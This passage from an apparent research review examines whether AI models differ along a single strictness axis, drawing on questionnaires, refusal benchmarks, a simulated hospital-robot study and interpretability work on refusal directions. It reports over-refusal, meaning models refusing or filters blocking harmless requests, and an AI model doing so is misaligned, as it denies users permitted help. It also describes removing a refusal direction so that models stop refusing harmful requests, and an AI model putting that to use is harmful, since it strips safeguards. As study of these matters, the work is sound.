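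Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to have more positive correlations with the component (r = 0.23), and socially desirable items more negative ones (r = −0.39). Both links held after adjustment for the other properties. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component.

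Format bias might also contribute. The researchers weighted items by how the answers varied together, not by the official scoring keys, so reverse-worded items did not correct for it. A simple habit of choosing high numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because it would link every item to the component in the same direction, and some items had negative links.

Models from the same developer can score far apart on this component. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5, on a range from about −10 to 8. A model near the socially desirable end might endorse statements about duty and self-control without being any more likely to refuse a request. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the questionnaires, such as a correlation with refusals, before they label a first component "strictness".

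### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared two ways of ranking the values and personality traits of eight open-weight models. One used standard questionnaires. The other used real user questions, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply.

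| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaires about values | 0.74 |
| Two questionnaires about personality | 0.77 |
| Values: questionnaires and replies | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Personality: questionnaires and replies | 0.11 to 0.26 |

The questionnaires may agree with each other because models can tell what they measure. When Song and colleagues asked models to identify the value or trait behind an item, average accuracy was 0.69 to 0.83 for questionnaire items and 0.09 for the replies, on a measure where 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going too long. The trait each item measured explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's personality answers before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it. The fall for values was smaller,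 from 53 to 43 per cent, and less certain.

The replies are related to the questionnaires, since people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. But the models chose among fixed replies, and they might show different values in free text.

That study compares the order of values within each model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another and comes closest to testing strictness. Its questionnaire had 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, which avoids the objection that human personality tests do not suit machines. A factor analysis of the answers gave five factors, including guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.

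Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them for guardedness, and 151 people rated a sample. The tested models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. The human and language-model ratings correlated at 0.63, so models seem to differ in caution in a way observers can recognise, but the questionnaire failed to measure that difference.

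Changing the format of the questions also changed how the models ranked. Contreras tested the same tendencies with statements to rate and with scenarios offering four possible actions, and the two rankings were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap between self-ratings and advice. All 25 of their models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time on dilemmas that divided people.

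Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than general ones, within limits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they would play a card game, and then gave them the task. Across three tasks, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. General personality questions did not predict the models' behaviour.

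When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between their answers and their behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the earlier answers had influenced the behaviour that followed. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, so even the high ones do not show that questionnaires can rank models.

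### Position effects in forced choices

Many tests of values avoid rating scales by making the model choose between two options, A and B. Testers usually swap the labels half the time to cancel any preference for a letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that swapping can conceal the preference instead. They had nine models answer 18 dilemmas in Korean, 40 times each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, even though the options were reversed for 20 of them. It therefore chose each value half the time, as a model with evenly balanced priorities would.

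Opus gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18, and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. The Sonnet result could be chance, since an indifferent model would do this on about a third of the dilemmas.

Won and colleagues also calculated how strongly each model favoured one value over the other, from 0 for an even split to 1 for always choosing the same value. Across the nine models, this index correlated at −0.986 with the share of dilemmas on which the letter stayed the same. The researchers point out that the two measures are related by definition, so the correlation is not a finding about the models.

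Better evidence comes from running the same models under different settings. Opus scored 0.34 on the index through Anthropic's command-line program, 0.66 through a direct connection, and 0.64 through a direct connection with reasoning switched on. Across those three setups, the share of dilemmas on which it kept choosing the same answer letter fell from 61 to 39 to 22 per cent. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning switched on. A tester who used only the original settings would have described both models as having weak priorities.

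Letter preference is unlikely to explain cases where two models clearly favour opposite values, because a model that sticks to one letter chooses each value about 50 per cent of the time. Such opposite choices made up 73 to 88 per cent of the measured distance between Grok 3 and five other models. With only 18 dilemmas, the size of these disagreements is uncertain, but their direction is harder to dismiss.

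### What survives the criticism

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and choice tasks. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk-taking, and they leave open whether their results extend to other subjects. They also found less bias in the ten proprietary models, which are the ones most people use. Bias in those models was no larger than in a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

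Some differences between models remain after format bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word was, with five repetitions. They separated each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words. These reactions, a form of model-by-context interaction, accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average. A model's unusual reactions on 13 scales also predicted its reactions on the 14th better than other models' reactions did. This supports the idea that models have profiles, although nobody has yet shown that these word ratings predict how models treat users.

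On the morality scale, models showed a substantial general tendency to rate high or low. Kriegmair and Wulff count this as bias, but a model that really judged everything more harshly would produce the same pattern. The harmless scenes Kirgis included are one check on this. Another would be to have models rate how wrong half the scenes are and how acceptable the other half are. Meyer and colleagues suggest a similar change, reversing the scale for half the items, but have not tested it.

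The strongest reply is that a model that refuses in its own words has no point on a scale or option letter to favour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about personality, namely self-reports, observer reports and records of behaviour, and a refusal belongs to the third. Meyer and colleagues warn that behavioural tasks were at least as vulnerable to format bias as questionnaires, but their tasks still required a choice between labelled options, such as two lotteries.

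Refusals still depend on test conditions. Opus 4.8 declined to pick a letter in 10.3 per cent of its answers to the 18 dilemmas over the direct connection, but never did so through the command-line program. It often declined on the grounds that a single letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation. When Won and colleagues added a system prompt like those used for agents to the direct connection, these refusals disappeared there too.

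### Benchmarks on which refusing always counts as a pass

Refusing always earns a pass on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so they resemble a questionnaire without reverse-worded items. Even if such benchmarks are highly reliable or correlate strongly with each other, they cannot distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that refuses only harmful requests.

Harmless requests do the work of reverse-worded items. With H and F again as the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, the formulas for trait and bias closely match those for separation and threshold:

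| Questionnaires | Refusals |
|---|---|
| trait = m + ½(Rf − Rr) | d′ = z(H) − z(F) |
| bias = ½(Rf + Rr) − m | c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] |

The bias that Meyer and colleagues describe corresponds to the threshold, apart from the conversion to z and the reversed sign of c. But agreeing with every statement in a personality test is a fault in the measurement, whereas users experience a model's tendency to refuse requests regardless of content, and this is much of what people mean by strictness. Correcting for that tendency would remove the difference that a strictness axis describes, as centring does with severity ratings.

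In OR-Bench, for example, refusals of toxic and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 across models. The formula (1 + r)/2 would attribute about 94 per cent of the differences between models to "bias", though this figure is rough because the formula assumes ordinary rather than rank correlations and equal spread in the two sets of refusals. Such a result would be a reason to discard the scores from a personality questionnaire, but for refusals it is what the one-axis view predicts.

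The criticism does carry over to claims about why a model scores well. A high score on a test containing only harmful requests is not evidence of good judgement about harm, and a large factor found only in such tests could reflect readiness to refuse anything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' strictness factor is easier to interpret because their data included over-refusal. A uniform readiness to refuse would affect every kind of request, so it cannot explain why requests for copyrighted text formed a separate dimension in the audit of HarmBench.

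Scoring methods can still introduce artefacts. If a benchmark passes any response that gives no harmful help, a model too weak to write working malware passes even if it doesn't refuse. Counting stock refusal phrases is also unreliable. In the study by Contreras, human raters tended to judge models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of −0.42.

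## Why the link between caution and over-refusal differs between studies

The main evidence for a single strictness scale is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 in OR-Bench and 0.84 in SSP-Bench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same trade-off, which appeared as a negative correlation between benchmark scores. But two audits from 2026 found almost no link between the two rates.

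### A hospital robot controlled by 72 models

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The models received 270 harmful instructions covering nine kinds of misconduct, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 rewrote each instruction to make it harmless and later judged the models' responses to both versions.

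On average, the 72 models violated medical ethics on 54.4 per cent of the harmful instructions, with individual models ranging from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. They refused an average of 11.9 per cent of the harmless ones, and 44 models refused fewer than 10 per cent. The rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was −0.099. Since a violation is roughly the opposite of a refusal, this implies a correlation of about +0.10 between caution and over-refusal. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.33, which excludes a correlation as strong as the one in OR-Bench.

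Within two developers' model families, however, versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Violations and over-refusal correlated at −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. Nakao and Takemoto looked for this pattern after noticing high over-refusal in particular versions, and they report it for only two of the six main families. Only the Claude result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for testing all six.

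### What the correlation measures

The definitions of separation (d′) and threshold (c) help to explain how these results can all be right. Rearranging them gives a model's two refusal rates on the z scale:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

A lower threshold raises both rates, while better separation raises the first and lowers the second. Across a pool of models, the covariance of the two rates is therefore

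Cov = Var(c) − ¼Var(d′),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. If separation and threshold are uncorrelated, both rates have the same variance, and their correlation is

r = (Var(c) − ¼Var(d′)) / (Var(c) + ¼Var(d′)).

A correlation of 0.89 would mean that the variance of the threshold is about 4.3 times that of separation, so thresholds are about twice as spread out. A correlation of zero would mean that thresholds are half as spread out as separation, not that all models have the same threshold. These figures are only illustrative, because the studies mostly report rank correlations of raw refusal rates, and separation and threshold may be correlated with each other. That would move r further from zero without changing its sign.

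A trade-off can disappear when model families are pooled. In an invented example, models R and S belong to one family, and T and U to another.

| Model | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| S | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| T | 3 | −0.5 | 98% | 16% |
| U | 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 2% |

Within each family, the model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. Across all four models, the correlation between the two refusal rates is zero, because the second family distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better. A single strictness scale would describe either family well but not all four models together, since R and U refuse the same share of harmful requests but very different shares of harmless ones.

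The correlation thus depends on which models the researchers chose. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. A correlation between finished models cannot establish that safety tuning causes over-refusal, although *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, treats the OR-Bench correlation as showing this. Measuring the effect of a change to one model requires experiments on that model. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a safety prompt made both Qwen3-VL and VisionReasoner refuse more harmful requests. Qwen3-VL also refused many more harmless requests, while VisionReasoner's refusals of harmless requests hardly changed.

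### Capability, age and family

The models in the robot study probably differed widely in separation. They ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters and were released between January 2024 and April 2026. Newer models tended to commit fewer violations (a rank correlation of −0.61 with release date), and among open-weight models, so did larger ones (−0.36 with size). The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones.

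Some of the weaker models both refused harmless instructions and complied with harmful ones. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57 per cent of the harmless instructions, the highest rate in the study, yet it violated medical ethics on more than 60 per cent of the harmful ones. It therefore refused harmless instructions at least as readily as harmful ones, a pattern that no change of threshold could produce. A pool with several such models will show a weaker link between caution and over-refusal than a pool of similarly capable models.

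The second audit that found no link is useful because it included OR-Bench prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and reported a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and unsafe compliance, meaning harmful answers to harmful requests. They conclude that safety is two-dimensional and that a model's refusal rate carries almost no information about how it handles harmful requests.

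That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model built for Hindi, refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, almost four times as many as any other model, and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 per cent of the harmful ones. Across the 22 models in the published OR-Bench results, the ordinary correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. The rank correlation, which OR-Bench reported and which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.32 with Airavata and −0.40 without it. Because more cautious models give fewer unsafe answers, the rank figures imply a weak positive correlation between caution and over-refusal, of about 0.3 to 0.4. With so few models, even these figures are statistically compatible with no link.

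The link is still much weaker than the 0.88 in Cui and colleagues' data for the full set of harmless prompts. A different choice of prompts cannot explain this, which leaves the models and the scoring as possible reasons. Several models in the newer audit rarely refused harmless prompts and rarely gave unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, refused 0.17 per cent of the harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers.

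Newer releases sometimes improve on both counts and sometimes trade one failure for the other, as two families in the OR-Bench results show:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

Qwen gave far fewer unsafe answers without refusing more harmless requests, which suggests that it became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama models refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers, as would be expected if their threshold for refusing had risen. The link between caution and over-refusal would therefore be strong in a study where most changes resemble Llama's, and weak or even reversed where most resemble Qwen's.

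A link can still appear when models from different families are pooled. Across the 19 models in *RefusalBench*, the refusal rates for harmless and dual-use biology prompts have a rank correlation of 0.88. The four Claude models all had high rates for both, which alone might have explained the correlation, but it is still 0.84 without them.

### How testers choose the harmless requests

The correlation also depends on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. If models could not tell the two sets apart, each model would refuse both at the same rate, and the correlation would be perfect. In the equation, separation would be zero for every model, so models would differ only in threshold.

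OR-Bench's harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. The robot study's harmless instructions are further from it, because GPT-5.4 wrote them by altering harmful instructions and had to remove the malicious intent and make each one serve the patient's welfare. It kept the original length and sentence structure but replaced the harmful verb. A model can be very cautious about doubtful instructions and still carry out a plainly helpful one, so over-refusal in the robot study may reveal little about the model's threshold for refusing.

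Selecting prompts that divide models can also strengthen the link, because it spreads out the scores. Deniz and colleagues favoured such prompts, rating each prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that respond acceptably. This value is highest when half the models do and zero when all or none do. Older safety tests had average scores of 97.5 per cent or more, too high to separate models well. The researchers used different models for selecting the prompts and for the final comparison, which reduces the risk that the selection favoured particular models.

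*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts from ten public test suites in August 2026. Its results allow a comparison of eight sets of harmless requests on the same models. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how closely the models' refusal rates on each set follow their refusal rates on 191 HarmBench requests.

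| Harmless requests from | Number of prompts | Refusal rates | Rank correlation with HarmBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5 to 5.7% | 0.94 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 to 32.8% | 0.94 |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 to 45.2% | 0.83 |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 to 11.9% | 0.83 |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3 to 1.7% | 0.31 |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 to 2.8% | 0.64 |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0 to 1.3% | 0.78 |
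| JailbreakBench | 100 | 3.0 to 10.0% | 0.64 |

The link between caution and over-refusal is stronger in all four of the larger prompt sets than in any of the smaller ones. PHTest shows the link even though its refusal rates are low, so low rates alone don't hide it. Its 2,027 prompts still produced at least 30 refusals per model. On XSTest, three of the six models refused only one prompt each and the highest total was seven, so one or two unusual answers can change how the models rank. This supports the explanation that XSTest disagreed with other over-refusal tests in SSP-Bench because it had become too easy. But six models are too few to settle the matter, and with so few, a correlation of 0.64 could easily arise by chance.

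Converting this study's OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench rates to d′ and c also provides a check on the equation. The standard deviation was 0.57 for the threshold (c) and 0.31 for separation (d′). With these values, the equation gives a correlation of about 0.86, somewhat below the observed 0.94. The equation assumes that separation and threshold are uncorrelated, but the stricter of these six models also tended to separate the requests better.

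Even large tests that share a label may measure different behaviour. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept. A study that pairs one test of harmful requests with one test of harmless requests could therefore find a different correlation if it replaced either test.

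### Errors in judging the responses

Random mistakes by a judge weaken a correlation, and judges make more of them when labeling harm than when labeling refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges to label every response. Across the tested models and benchmarks, the two judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of unsafe compliance at only 0.356. The judges disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

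A standard formula estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Using agreement between the judges as the reliability gives a multiplier of √(0.990 × 0.356), or 0.59. Even a perfect correlation would then appear as 0.59, and the observed rank correlation of 0.32 would correspond to a true one of about 0.54. This estimate is rough because most models gave almost no unsafe answers on three of the four benchmarks, so they differed too little for two judges to agree well on a ranking.

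*Safety for Whom?* describes a similar problem in comparing versions of a model during training. Two measures of harmful behaviour seemed to disagree when scores were near the minimum or maximum, but agreed closely once the training data produced larger changes.

Random error is a less convincing explanation for the robot study, because violation rates that were mostly noise would not have followed release date so closely. Systematic error is possible, because the study used only one judge, GPT-5.4, which belongs to one of the model families tested and also wrote the harmless instructions. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses by hand and found the judge's scores broadly consistent with their own, but they did not measure agreement formally.

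One of the study's results suggests that its two rates do not always reflect the same kind of refusal. The researchers took the 17 models with the most violations and added to their prompts a reminder to behave responsibly. MedGemma 4B's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent, yet all 17 models still violated medical ethics on at least 71.9 per cent of the harmful instructions. If the reminder had only lowered MedGemma's threshold for refusing, it would have stopped most of the violations too.

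Models may also refuse differently when controlling a robot than when chatting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models apply a different refusal threshold when they have access to a tool, even before anyone tells them to use it. If this shift is larger in some models than in others, ranking the models by threshold would give a different order in the robot study than in chat. The robot study cannot test this because it did not include a chat version of its instructions.

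### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal has fallen sharply on older general tests. Claude 2.1 refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, while the six models that Jordan tested refused between 6.2 and 32.8 per cent of them. A model that refuses fewer harmless prompts is not always better at distinguishing them from harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the OR-Bench prompts than the older and smaller GPT-5 mini (9.9 per cent against 25.9), but it also refused fewer of HarmBench's harmful requests (71.2 per cent against 94.2).

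Some recent models refuse much more in computer security and biology. On *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Anthropic's service refused 80 per cent of the items sent to Claude Fable 5 and 64 per cent of those sent to Claude Opus 5. The rates fell to 41 per cent for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributed 99.4 per cent of these refusals to restrictions on harmful cyber content, and no provider refused requests to any of the other 16 models in the study. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 answered only six cases in a rare-disease diagnosis test, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none.

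Many of these refusals come from a filter that stops the request before the model can answer. Of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests, 50.1 per cent came from such a filter, and most of the requests it blocked were labelled harmless. Whether to count them changes how strict Opus 5 appears:

| Opus 5 | HarmBench requests refused | Hard harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals written by the model | 59.7% | 6.2% |
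| Refusals by the model or the filter | 94.3% | 23.6% |

Judged by its written refusals alone, Opus 5 is the most lenient of the six models on both tests. When requests blocked by the filter also count as refusals, it has the second-highest refusal rate on HarmBench and the third-highest on OR-Bench-Hard. These rankings leave out the other models' blocked requests, which were far fewer. The correlation between the two tests falls only from 0.94 to 0.89, because the filter raises both rates. A filter for one topic raises both rates only when both tests include requests on that topic. If only the harmless set contained security questions, the filter would raise over-refusal without raising refusals of harmful requests, and the measured link would weaken.

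## Whether refusal has a single control inside the model

If a network contained a single internal control for refusal, turning it up would make the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, as an external filter could. A model's strictness might then be the setting of that control, and not just a summary of its answers.

Researchers look for a single refusal control in a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, produces a list of 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. A direction is a pattern of change across the whole list. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for requests the model refuses and subtract the average for requests it answers. If the lists had only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones would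 give the direction (2, 0), so refusal would show up entirely in the first number.

Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form the direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When each direction consists of thousands of numbers, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

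A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers strengthen the direction (a form of steering) or weaken it while the model responds, and see whether its answers change.

### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in the activations of each chat model studied that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A single control like this would act as a threshold. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found that several independent directions could control refusal. Every model tested had regions of up to five dimensions in which any direction affected refusal.

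Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked whether models refuse in the same way when their reasons for refusing differ. They used 11 categories of prompt and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen). Six categories concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four covered requests that a model cannot properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities it lacks or treat it as a human. The last category, labelled "over-refusal", came from XSTest.

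For each category, the researchers derived a direction by comparing 32 prompts that a model should decline with 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The six safety directions were fairly similar to one another (0.51 to 0.92), but some pairs from different groups were almost unrelated. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because new samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99.

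However, some of the similarity may come from the method. Ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the same pool, and subtracting the same thing from different averages makes the results more alike. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, even directions for six unrelated concepts, including tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.53 when they shared comparison sentences.

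Although the directions differed, steering along them had similar effects on refusal. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts, whichever direction the researchers used. That is weak evidence for a common control, since differences cannot show when a model refuses nearly everything. Lower strengths are more informative:

| Source of Gemma's steering direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
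|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Requests needing abilities it lacks | 30 | 91% | 38% |
| Requests needing abilities it lacks | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions differ mainly in how strongly the researchers had to apply them, and much less in the trade-off between the two kinds of refusal. At a strength of 30, they seem to cause quite different amounts of over-refusal, but doubling the strength of the weaker two brings them close to the crime direction on both measures. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which hardly changed refusals even at the highest strength tested.

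The choice of direction also affected the reasons a model gave. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all 25 sampled responses cited its limitations as a machine. Along the direction for professional advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, which gave safety reasons in about half of its responses even along the first direction.

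With the safety direction weakened, Gemma refused at most 15 per cent of the test prompts in any safety category, but still refused 34 to 45 per cent of those in the four categories of requests it could not properly answer. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a large common component but also have components specific to each type of refusal. They make no claim about much larger models.

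### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual "refusal direction" separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, so it could represent harm, refusal or both. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless requests that a model had refused with harmless requests it had answered, to hold harmfulness constant. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which suggests that the usual direction may largely reflect the harmfulness of the requests used to find it.

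Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then responded wrongly. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. A harmless request that the model refused therefore resembled other harmless requests at the first point and other refused requests at the second. This suggests that some over-refusal happens even though the model represents the request as harmless.

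In a second test, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret, because a direction that only encouraged negative words would also produce "No". A reader of the researchers' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned whether "No" was a refusal at all here, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, by prompting the words of a refusal.

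*HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In the two models it examined in most detail, these directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

This arrangement resembles signal detection theory, with harmfulness as the evidence and refusal as the decision. If the comparison holds, separation (d′) would depend partly on how well a model represents harm, and the threshold (c) would depend on how much evidence triggers a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model could therefore have a single control for refusal and still be lenient about fraud because it represents fraud poorly.

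Refusal may also draw on different information in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this by swapping activations between matched requests, first in full and then only the part carrying moral content. In OLMo 3 7B, the moral part reproduced 66 per cent of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of its effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent. Changing how Llama represents right and wrong would therefore probably alter both its judgements and its refusals, while the same change in OLMo might alter mainly its judgements.

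The evidence for OLMo comes from 42 pairs of requests, too few to establish the gap between judgement and refusal with confidence. OLMo is also an unusual model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17 per cent of the most clearly harmful requests in one of the study's tests.

### How models represent moral categories

The equivalent for moral judgement would be a single control for condemning. Directions for cruelty, cheating and disloyalty would nearly coincide if models had only a general detector of wrongdoing, and would be unrelated if models handled each kind of wrong separately.

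The evidence falls between these two. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained one probe for each of the six moral foundations, using 32 pairs of sentences per foundation. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, the six probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts tested in the same way.

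With an average cosine of 0.26, the six directions can still differ a lot. If every pair had this cosine, their largest common component would account for (1 + 5 × 0.26)/6, or 38 per cent, of their variation, which matches the study's measurement. Random directions would give about 17 per cent. The common component may also reflect emotion rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more emotional than neutral ones and the non-moral concepts did not fully control for this.

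The directions did not form the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.10. The study used models from one developer that had not yet been trained to behave as chatbots.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covered seven models from four families, each before and after chatbot training. It found directions for five moral foundations, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Even before chatbot training, all seven models distinguished posts about each foundation from control posts about breaches of ordinary social norms, though only modestly, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

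Neither study shows that models use separate mechanisms to reach moral verdicts. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) consider unfinished sentences, such as one about stealing medicine for a dying child that stops after the word "morally". Such a sentence concerns morality, requires a judgement of someone's conduct and contains a moral cue word. A component that affects whether the model continues with "justified" or "wrong" could be responding to any of the three.

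To separate these explanations, the researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases whose categories five people had checked. Some pairs differed in a moral standard, and others in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. A third group described things without judging anyone's conduct. They showed each pair to 14 models, with and without the word "morally". They had already identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that most influenced each model's moral answers.

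These heads were just as important for other kinds of judgement. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the ratio of the moral share to the other normative share was 0.90. Adding a single direction to the activations also shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgements alike in all 14 models. Many of the internal features that had seemed moral were mainly responding to the word "morally".

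The models still represented which standard applied. When asked which one applied to a pair, they favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent. The results suggest that the models use one general mechanism for evaluation, with a small contribution from the type of norm. Changing that mechanism might make a model harsher about theft, bad manners and ugly murals alike.

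### From one model to differences between models

Even if a single control governed refusal inside every model, that would not show that models differ along a single axis. Suppose two models, V and W, both refuse when the evidence of harm reaches a score of 2.

| Model | Evidence from a chemistry request | Evidence from a political request | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 1 | Chemistry only |
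| W | 1 | 3 | Politics only |

Adding 1 to the evidence makes V and W each refuse both requests, so each model has a single control that works in every context. But neither model is stricter overall, because they assess the requests differently. Steering experiments would find one control in each model, even though a table of their refusals would show a model-by-context interaction.

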